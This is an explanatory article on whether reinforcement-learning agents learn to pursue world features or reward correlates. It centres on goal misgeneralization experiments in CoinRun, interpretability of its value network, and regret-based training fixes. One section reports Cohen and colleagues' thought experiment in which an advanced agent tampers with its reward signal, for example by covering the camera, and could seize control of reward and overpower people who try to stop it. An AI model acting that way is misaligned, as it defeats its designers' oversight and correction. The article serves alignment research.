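# What deep reinforcement learning agents learn to value: features of the world or correlates of reward

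## What it means for a trained agent to value something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a factory floor, and from time to time it receives a reward, a number indicating how good or bad the result was. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to adjust language models such as ChatGPT after their initial training on text.

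Designers choose the reward, but their choice does not determine what the trained network will pursue. A network rewarded for collecting coins may learn to pursue coins, the spot where coins lay during training, or a counter that goes up with each coin. These goals produce similar behavior as long as the coins are still in that spot and each one raises the counter. It is an open question which goal training tends to produce, and in particular whether networks learn to pursue features of the outside world or things that report and carry the reward, such as the counter.

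A deep reinforcement learning agent values something if it acts to bring it about across many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where doing so requires giving something up. This definition does not imply that the agent has feelings or conscious wishes.

### The training loop

A wheeled robot might be trained in a long room with a coin at the right-hand end, under a yellow lamp. When the robot's gripper closes on the coin, a sensor sends the number 10 to the training program, a display on the wall adds 10 to a running total, and the episode ends. The robot earns 0 at every other moment.

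At each step the robot's camera supplies an observation, the robot acts, the room changes, and the training program receives a reward. The part of the network that picks the action is the policy, or actor. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, defines a policy as a rule for deciding what to do; in a typical game agent the rule takes in an observation and gives out a probability for each available action. Alongside the policy there is usually a value network, or critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come:

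V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here s is the current situation, and rₜ is the reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over all the outcomes that chance and the policy's choices could produce.

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a coin that counts for 10 when the robot picks it up now counts for 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. From the middle of the room, a robot with a half-trained policy turns right half the time and reaches the coin two steps later. The other half of the time, it turns left and the episode ends at an empty wall. The value of the middle of the room is then 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.05. Under a policy that always turns right, the same spot has a value of 8.1, so value depends on both the situation and the policy.

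Discounting also favours speed. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps but only 0.84 after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the assumed chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

Many game agents learn by comparing the return that follows the actor's choice with the critic's estimate. Suppose the robot turns right and collects the coin. The return of 8.1 exceeds the estimate of 4.05 by 4.05, so the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make a right turn more probable in situations that look like this one. If the robot turns left, the return is zero, which is 4.05 below the estimate, and a left turn becomes less probable. The expected difference between an action's return and the estimate is called the action's advantage. Over millions of steps, these adjustments turn a random policy into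 a competent one.

The term "value network" can mislead, because a high output from the network is a forecast of reward, which is not in itself a preference. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and in many designs engineers can discard the value network once training ends.

### Where the reward goes

In most game agents reward changes the weights and is not an input to the network. Murphy's notation makes this visible. The action depends on the agent's internal state and the weights, and the internal state depends on earlier states, actions and observations. Reward appears only in the separate rule that revises the weights. The sample code in the tutorial from OpenAI has the same shape: observations go in, actions come out, and there is no slot for reward. (The tutorial also describes the agent as one that "perceives" a reward signal, a common way of speaking that blurs the point.)

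If someone freezes the trained robot's weights and unplugs the coin sensor, the robot's input doesn't change, and it rolls to the same places as before. Experimenters rely on this. *CoinRun* (2023), a study of agents in the platform game of that name, gives the agents no reward information in its test levels.

Some agents do take information about reward as input. An agent that faces two slot machines with unknown odds has to remember which pulls paid out, and Murphy describes agents whose internal state summarises past rewards along with past observations. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposes a network that takes a desired total of future reward as a command, together with the time left to earn it, and outputs actions to match. An agent can also observe reward indirectly. The coin robot has no input for reward, but it can see the wall display through its camera.

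### Four things the robot might track

After training, at least four candidates could be steering the robot.

| Candidate | In the coin room | What the robot would do once they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Intended object | The coin | Follow the coin to the left-hand end |
| External proxy | The right-hand end, or the yellow lamp | Go there with no coin in sight |
| Visible reward correlate | The total on the wall display | Seek whatever raises the total, coin or no coin |
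| Reward signal | The 10 that reaches the training program | Make the sensor send 10 by any means, even with the display off |

In the training room, all of these targets lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them, including the intended object. Which target the agent learns therefore depends on how easily the network picks up a colour or a direction, how varied the training rooms were, and what the network had learned before. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and found that they headed for the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. A robot could also learn more than one target, going for the coin when it is in view and drifting right when it is not.

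The robot's camera picks up the coin, the lamp and the display, but not the reward signal, which is the 10 in the training program. To pursue the reward signal, the network would need some internal model of the process that trains it. A small network that has only ever seen one room has little to build such a model from, while a language model trained on text about reinforcement learning has much more.

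### The box that reports how good the world is

An agent that observes its reward might have to work out for itself how the reward signal differs from what it stands for. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers what a very capable agent would conclude. In its thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is. The box is always right, so the usual worry that the designers measured the wrong thing does not arise. A camera points at the box, a text-recognition program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

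Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience. On the world-state reading, reward equals the number on the box, which represents the state of the world. On the signal reading, reward equals the number the camera records. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, meaning far from and near to the agent's computation. If the box showed 0.3 yesterday and 0.6 today, the camera also recorded 0.3 and 0.6. A thousand more days of matching numbers would favour neither hypothesis. The coin room has the same structure, because "the robot collected the coin" and "the sensor sent 10" are true of exactly the same episodes.

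A version for general readers, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes an experiment that would distinguish the world-state interpretation of reward from the signal interpretation. The agent slips a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the paper shows 1 while the box shows 0.4, the reward is 1, as the signal interpretation predicts and the world-state interpretation does not. No experiment can favor the world-state interpretation over the signal interpretation, because the reward always reaches the agent through the signal. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that the agent can never separate the message from what it refers to, and that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what pleased the designers.

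One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and marking those rewards as mistakes. Cohen answered that the signal reading could be amended to fit this training. If the designers cancel a reward by pressing a button, the amended reading is that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each amendment makes the reading more complicated, and Cohen left open whether designers could force enough amendments that an agent would dismiss the reading from the start.

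The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of reward at least as well as a person would, and that it plans rationally, including recognising when information is worth having. It also assumes that the agent does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the world-state reading, and that the test requires little sacrifice. (The paper's warnings about catastrophe depend on the further assumptions that an agent could seize control of its reward and could beat anyone who tried to stop it.) Cohen expects the assumption about bias to fail for a chess program. "Winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game, and pawn moves offer hardly any way to test the difference. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may also skip the test, because experimenting would use up too much of that short period.

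The coin robot meets almost none of these conditions. Its network does not receive reward, and it stops learning once the weights are frozen. Cohen has in mind an agent that must work out its goal while it acts, such as one that plays a series of unfamiliar video games and can do well only by attending to something like the score. So the thought experiment does not predict what a small game agent will do. But its point about data still applies to such an agent, because if two things always coincide in the data, we cannot tell from the data which of them the agent has come to pursue.

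Cohen was also asked on Hear This Idea about the objection that trained agents need not want reward at all, and he replied that much of the disagreement is verbal. In his view, "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it simply wants to win" describe the same program, one with a very strong bias towards a single hypothesis. He was talking about advanced agents, and for them the reply has some force. It is less convincing for a small frozen network, which may have no hypothesis about reward.

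### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to know what a network pursues have to change its situation or look inside it. The most direct method is a separation test, in which the experimenter moves the coin to the left, leaves the lamp on the right, and watches where the robot goes. The test requires no theory of the network's internals, but it needs careful scoring. A robot that gets stuck halfway shows a lack of skill but reveals nothing about its goal, so Langosco and colleagues count such failures separately. A robot that rolls right may also pick up a coin in passing, so *CoinRun* compares its trained agent with a baseline that chooses randomly among rightward moves. A separation test can also distinguish only between the two things it separates. Moving the coin away from the lamp doesn't separate the coin from the reward signal, and the dispute over what the evidence as a whole proves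 begins there.

An experimenter can estimate how strongly the display attracts a robot by lengthening the detour to it until the robot stops going. Suppose the coin is two steps away and visiting the display would add four more. With γ at 0.9, the visit lowers the coin's discounted value from 8.1 to 5.31. A robot that makes the detour anyway, and takes the short path when the display is absent, is giving up 2.79 to visit the display. The run without the display is needed to rule out bad navigation as the reason for the detour.

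The remaining methods examine the inside of the network, and they require a distinction between what the network represents and what affects the robot's behavior. The network might accurately represent the number on the display even though the number has no effect on what the robot does. A policy that amounts to "go right" will also take the robot to the far wall even if the network doesn't represent the wall.

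Attribution divides a network's output among parts of its input or among internal features. If the value network's estimate is 7.29, an attribution method might assign most of it to the patch of the image that contains the coin. This is evidence that the estimate depends on the coin. But the estimate is a forecast of reward, so it takes a further argument to conclude that the coin also influences the robot's choices.

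A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity, such as the coin's position, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it. Success can be easy, because any network that processes camera images will retain much of what was in them.

Activation edits test whether a network uses the information it encodes. The experimenter changes the internal numbers that seem to encode the coin's position so that they indicate an empty corner. If those numbers guide the robot, it rolls to the corner. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide. But a large edit can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and information can affect behavior without representing a goal. Changing the network's record of an obstacle would also change the robot's path, but that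 wouldn't show that the robot values obstacles. The evidence for a goal is stronger when the robot heads to the edited location from many starting points and goes around whatever is in the way.

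## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must run and jump past monsters, saws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. The game is part of Procgen, OpenAI's suite of games for measuring how well agents handle levels they haven't seen before. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. This makes the game a convenient place to look for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in unfamiliar situations.

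In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The agent saw only pixels and its network had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image. It received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the episode, and 0 for everything else. The team then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level and ran the agent without further training.

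The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. It still cleared obstacles and dodged enemies on the way, which distinguishes this result from an ordinary breakdown. (The slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrate a breakdown, or capability failure, with an agent that receives a picture with altered contrast.)

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. The team expects networks to prefer proxies that are easier to learn, either because they rest on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Running right fits this description because an agent can make progress to the right at almost any moment but touches the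 coin only once per level.

"Move right" is a guess about what the agent learned. An agent that had learned "reach the end of the level" or "go to the tall wall" would have behaved the same way, although a further test in which the agent could get past the end wall favours "move right".

### How many misplaced coins it takes

The team then trained a series of agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. When 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, the agent reached the end without the coin much less often. Larger shares reduced these runs further.

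The size of this effect is surprising, because an agent that always runs right loses less than 2% of the available reward when the coin is misplaced in 2% of levels. It still bumps into some of the misplaced coins. The reward rule was the same for every agent, so the improvement came entirely from the levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

An agent can collect a coin just by passing through it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched a coin it could not see. Suppose an agent touches 50 invisible coins in 100 levels. If it also collects 50 visible coins, we have no sign that the coin affects it, whereas 60 would suggest some attraction. In the actual experiment, even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of levels missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had a weak influence on its behavior.

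Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran past it. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they collected most of their coins by accident. The misgeneralization therefore does not depend on one algorithm or on a lack of memory.

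Shah and colleagues also varied where the coin could appear in training. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins throughout the level at test. A rule such as "search the last stretch" would have earned full reward in training but failed at test, so the agents' success suggests that they had learned to respond to the coin itself.

Both remedies require a designer to know which feature to vary. That feature is easy to identify in CoinRun, but many features stay constant in a realistic training environment, and Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate all the ones that matter.

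### A gap of 3.63 percentage points

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on the same scale and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, which collected the coin in 55.50% of levels.

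With so many test levels, the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be luck. It is still weak evidence of an interest in coins, because the trained agent is better than the random program at staying alive. An agent that avoids lava and monsters gets further through the level and passes more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may explain the whole difference. The invisible-coin baseline controls for skill, because the same trained agent plays in both cases. The two teams' scores do not match because they used different baselines.

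In one episode, the standard agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, while the coin lay in plain view on the ground behind the agent. Reaching the wall does not end a level, which can last for 1,000 steps, so the agent had time to turn back.

Armstrong and colleagues then tried to repair the agent with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The algorithm collected pictures from 50 of the new levels, without reward information, and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded pictures from training. It produced two candidate reward rules, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent trained on the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose the coin rule, the agent trained on it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for it in the situation that had trapped the standard agent.

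Even an agent that pursues coins fails in more than a quarter of the levels, so the realistic range of scores runs from about 55% to about 72%. The standard agent's score is less than a quarter of the way up that range. The comparison is uneven, though, because the agent that reached 71.70%, unlike the standard agent, had also trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Because ACE is proprietary, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other methods.

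### Whether the policy registers the coin

An agent might run past a coin because it detects the coin but does not act on it, or because its network barely encodes coins at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation while testing a safety measure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They had a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent, trained with randomly placed coins, whenever the standard agent's action probabilities showed high uncertainty.

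The agent's requests for help clustered at the far right wall and were rare near the coin, which suggests that the agent did not treat a coin in the middle of a level as unusual. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that the expected coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin by the wall, so standing at the wall with nothing happening was itself unfamiliar. Handing over control at random moments worked better than any of the rules based on the agent's uncertainty.

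The team then trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The first received the screen image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the features that the standard agent's policy computed from the screen. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time with it absent, mostly near ledges, where a good jump often leads to a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's features do not appear to represent the coin.

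This evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been easier for the second program to use than a faint coin signal, and an earlier layer of the network could hold information that later layers discard. A probe for the coin's position would be a more direct check. Still, the conclusion makes sense, because when the coin is always at the end during training, a policy that runs right gains little from knowing where it is.

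### When running right counts as a goal

A thermostat or a wind-up toy can behave consistently without having a goal in any interesting sense, so an agent that consistently moves right does not necessarily have the goal of moving right. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that merely follows a habit. They adapted a framework by Orseau and colleagues for comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in a run.

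p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first line gives the probability of the run if a goal-seeking agent produced it, averaged over every possible goal R using prior weights η(R). The second line does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules that map each observation to an action. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. The same calculation can indicate which goal the agent has, because goals that predict the observed runs well gain weight.

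The team tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four types of trajectory from set recipes rather than by training agents, so they knew the correct classification in advance. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all with equal prior weight.

| Trajectory type | How the path runs | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path from a random start to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
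| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from a random start, unless the path meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing paths, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. Since these are natural logarithms, the agent explanation makes such a path e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable as the device explanation does. For the capability failure, the device explanation is slightly better, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 7%. The robust and misgeneralizing paths both correctly count as goal-directed, and the misgeneralizing ones can be identified as failures only by their low reward.

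The test was fairly easy because each device could observe only the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty space, and no rule based on so little information can reach the same square efficiently from all over the grid. In CoinRun, the simple rule "run right and jump when something is in the way" might predict the agent's behavior quite well. Whether the agent explanation would be more probable there depends on how much the devices can observe and how much prior weight the simple ones receive. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate this for CoinRun. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal therefore rests on an informal judgment about its behavior.

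Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. They consider a system's behavior consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it would perform well after a small amount of further training. Otherwise, they classify the failure as a capability failure.

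The findings of Trinh and colleagues cast doubt on whether CoinRun meets this requirement. If the policy hardly encodes the coin, it might need to learn to recognise coins before it could pursue them, in which case the failure would be partly perceptual. An experimenter could investigate this by briefly retraining a standard agent on levels with misplaced coins and comparing its progress with a new network's.

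Some later work uses the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it in a case study to an agent that learned to cross a small grid with the goal and the lava in fixed positions, then got stuck when either one was moved. Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, getting stuck is closer to a capability failure.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

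Langosco and colleagues succeeded with misplaced coins in 2% of levels, but they tried no smaller share except zero, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The 2025 team studied how rare such levels can be before they stop helping, first mathematically and then in three maze games, but not in CoinRun.

The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that pursuing a proxy conflicts with the true goal in only 1% of the training levels. Even if a policy that always pursues the proxy earns nothing in those levels, its average return is at most 0.01 below the optimum. Training in practice stops short of the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, the training objective does not rule this policy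 out. If pursuing the proxy then lowers the return by more than 0.5 in every level after training, the same policy's average will be more than 0.5 below the optimum. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Which policy the network learns depends on its inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

The alternative is to train against an adversary that selects levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that runs past misplaced coins has high regret on levels that contain them, so the adversary selects more of those levels. Ideally, training produces a minimax-regret policy, one whose worst-case regret is as low as possible.

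The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return after deployment. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels in deployment, so the agent's regret there cannot exceed its worst-case regret. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy plays every level optimally and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has a regret of at most ε, but only on levels the adversary can choose. The basic version of the theorem also requires that the policy can observe the whole level, and the guarantee weakens when part of the level is hidden.

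In the experiments, a mouse moved through mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The proxy was the top-left corner in one game, a dish that usually held the cheese in another, and collecting keys in a third. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key games generalized correctly only when at least about 10% of levels separated the proxy from the true goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The required share therefore varies by game, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun won't always be enough.

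Two existing methods approximate the regret-seeking adversary. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels to create similar ones. In the corner game, both prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of the levels separated the goals. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible return on each level, it was robust at every nonzero share of such levels the team tried, down to one in 100,000.

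The best possible return is usually not known exactly, so a practical method has to estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This worked badly in the key game, because agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on the levels that mattered, which made the estimated regret too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The adversaries also did poorly when separating levels were very rare. If there were none, the adversaries could help only when their edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Even some of the better agents failed on particular cheese positions.

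Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a simpler adversary that chose the levels with the lowest return. In most runs of the corner game, about 80% of the levels it stored had cheese that the mouse could not reach. The agents learned almost nothing. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on an impossible level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

In the dish game, ordinary training eventually succeeded when one level in 1,000 was a separating level, but only after running beyond the usual 200 million steps. When separating levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

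The dish game also shows that a feature's prominence in the input can influence whether an agent learns to pursue it. The main experiments encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observation and the cheese's position once. When the team encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few separating levels. The extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish, even though they added no information and did not change the reward.

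All of these methods assume that the reward is also correct on the unusual levels. As long as only the coin gives the reward of 10, a regret-maximizing adversary can discourage an agent from pursuing the right-hand wall, but it cannot make the agent pursue the coin rather than the reward signal.

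## What the CoinRun value network responds to

CoinRun agents run past misplaced coins, but the critic could still assign high value to coins, because the policy chooses actions without using the critic's estimate. In 2020 a team led by Jacob Hilton examined the internals of a CoinRun network and found that its value estimate rose when the network detected a coin. But in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to a similar network's value estimate.

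### Dividing the estimate among objects

Hilton's team trained its network on the original version of CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The network has no memory and receives one small image at a time, with two grey squares in the top-left corner whose shades indicate the agent's speed. It outputs a value estimate (the critic) and a score for each of nine actions (the actor). The actor and critic share all the earlier layers, so they use the same internal features.

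Since the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value network's estimate amounts to a discounted probability of finishing the level. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the estimate for an agent certain to reach the coin in 50 steps should be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

The team attributed this estimate to the activations of a hidden layer, the third of five that scan the image with small filters. At each position in the image, the layer computes 32 numbers, called channels, which respond to different visual patterns. A simple method would multiply each activation by the estimate's sensitivity to it. But the sensitivity can change as the activation grows, so the team used integrated gradients, a method that averages the sensitivity along a straight path from zero:

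attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the set of activations for the image, F is the part of the network that turns them into the estimate, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with every activation in the layer at zero. If the two estimates are 0.95 and 0.80, the attributions sum to 0.15. The coin's patch of the image might account for 0.10, a wall for 0.08 and an enemy for −0.03.

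This produces thousands of numbers per image. To condense them, the team collected attributions from a few thousand images in a table, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. Attributions can be negative, so the team first separated the positive and negative parts. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One lists a few recurring combinations of channels, and the other gives the amount of each combination in each row. Most of the combinations were close to single channels.

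The team labeled each combination by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One analysis with four combinations produced features for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative. The labels are approximate, since the coin feature also responded strongly to the grey square that shows horizontal speed when the agent was running right at full speed.

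### Mistaken coins and saws

The team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the estimate implied, and found two cases in which the network detected an object that wasn't there. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The network misidentified it as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the agent was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The network misidentified it as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but most of the effect came from the agent's image.

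These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behavior, but they show that the estimate can respond to a coin-like shape even when there is no coin. A rise of three points is also large for an estimate that was only five points short of certainty.

The team then edited the network's weights to test whether the features affected its play. If v is the combination of channels for buzzsaws, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

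P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The team ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
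| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly increased failures of the intended kind, which is good causal evidence that the features do what their labels suggest. With buzzsaws made invisible in the game itself, the original network failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. Compared with that rate, editing the network to blind it to buzzsaws removed only about 39% of the benefit of seeing them. Further attempts reached only about 50% without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

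Both edits concerned hazards. An agent has to avoid saws whether its goal is to reach the coin, reach the wall or just move right, so these edits don't show which goal it has. Removing the coin feature and checking whether the agent's route changes would be more informative.

### A network that tracks the time left

Hilton's team also trained a network on only 100 levels. Its estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded mainly to background objects that have no effect on the game.

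*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains why a critic would learn this. It compares two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game, that begin with equivalent scenes but have different backgrounds. In both, the best first action is to move right. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a reward of 10 for finishing and γ at 0.999, the first level is worth 9.76 at the start and the second 9.51. The opening scenes don't differ in any way that matters to the game, so a critic can predict the difference in value only by recognising the level. The shorter level has a black background and the longer one a blue background, so assigning a higher value to black backgrounds works in training but doesn't help in new levels.

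The policy doesn't need this information. Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the critic separate networks, and penalised the policy if another program could use its features to identify which of two moments in a level came first. The resulting agents got the best scores at the time on unseen Procgen levels.

When Hilton's team varied the number of training levels, the share of features that two researchers could interpret also changed, along with the agent's success in new levels. The figures below are averages over two networks for each number of training levels.

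| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The team proposed a diversity hypothesis to explain this. It holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as the layout of objects, when, and only when, the training data vary widely at that level. Without that diversity, a network can succeed by memorising and gains nothing from features that work more generally. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies from level to level, and the interpretable features detect objects. The interpretability ratings are noisy evidence. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%, and the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly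 the estimate rose. The team considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

CoinRun's levels also lack diversity in where the coin appears. It is always at the end, so training on even 100,000 generated levels doesn't require the network to distinguish the coin from its usual surroundings.

The 100-level network uses the background objects as a clock, and nothing suggests that the agent would go out of its way to reach them, so it would be odd to say that the network values them. For the network trained on many levels, positive attribution to a coin means that the critic treats it as a sign that reward is near, which doesn't show that the network values the coin itself. The value estimate does depend on external features such as coins, saws and walls, but CoinRun has no score on the screen, so the network had no visible reward correlate to use instead.

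### Taking the coin out of view

Koch and colleagues tested the critic more directly by separating the coin from the end of the level. They compared its average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. The coin had no statistically significant effect at any stage. The team concluded that the critic, like the policy, had learned a proxy.

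An effect too small to detect in 950 images may still exist. Koch and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the value estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and coins, enemies and buzzsaws stood out only occasionally. The team acknowledges that the coin might still matter somewhat to the estimate.

To test whether the policy and the critic had learned the same proxy, the researchers then made the end wall passable, so that the agent could stop there or keep going. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lay during training, and fell once the agent went through.

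Suppose the estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. Neither staying nor going through brings a reward, so we can compare them by discounting the estimate for the next step and subtracting the current one. Staying gives 0.999 × 9 − 9 = −0.009, while going through gives 0.999 × 6 − 9 = −3.006. An agent that followed the critic would stay, or come back if it had gone past the wall. But the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

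The critic had learned to value the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the policy had learned to move right instead of seeking the wall. Koch and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The area beyond the wall was unlike anything in training, so the critic's estimate and the agent's action there have little basis in experience. The agent's choice at the wall itself is harder to dismiss, because almost every successful training level had ended there.

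### Why the two studies seem to conflict

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier forum post from the same project, describes applying the Hilton team's tools to levels with misplaced coins. The coin generally lost its positive attribution. The factorization no longer produced a clear coin feature, and coins appeared in several features alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground. The two researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also ran the Hilton team's published network in the modified levels, where it ignored coins and went to the end, as their own did.

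The network in this last result is the same one whose reward estimate had risen by three points when a false coin appeared, so a coin can evidently affect a network's reward estimate even if the policy doesn't pursue coins.

In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Hilton agreed that the agent was clearly trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin, but he saw several problems with the analysis of its internals. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the agent's speed. Either the missing squares or the unfamiliar coin positions could have disturbed the network's features.

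Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the modified levels both to select the important features and to measure their attribution. The factorization keeps only the strongest features, so it could omit a coin feature that still had a weak influence. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the modified ones.

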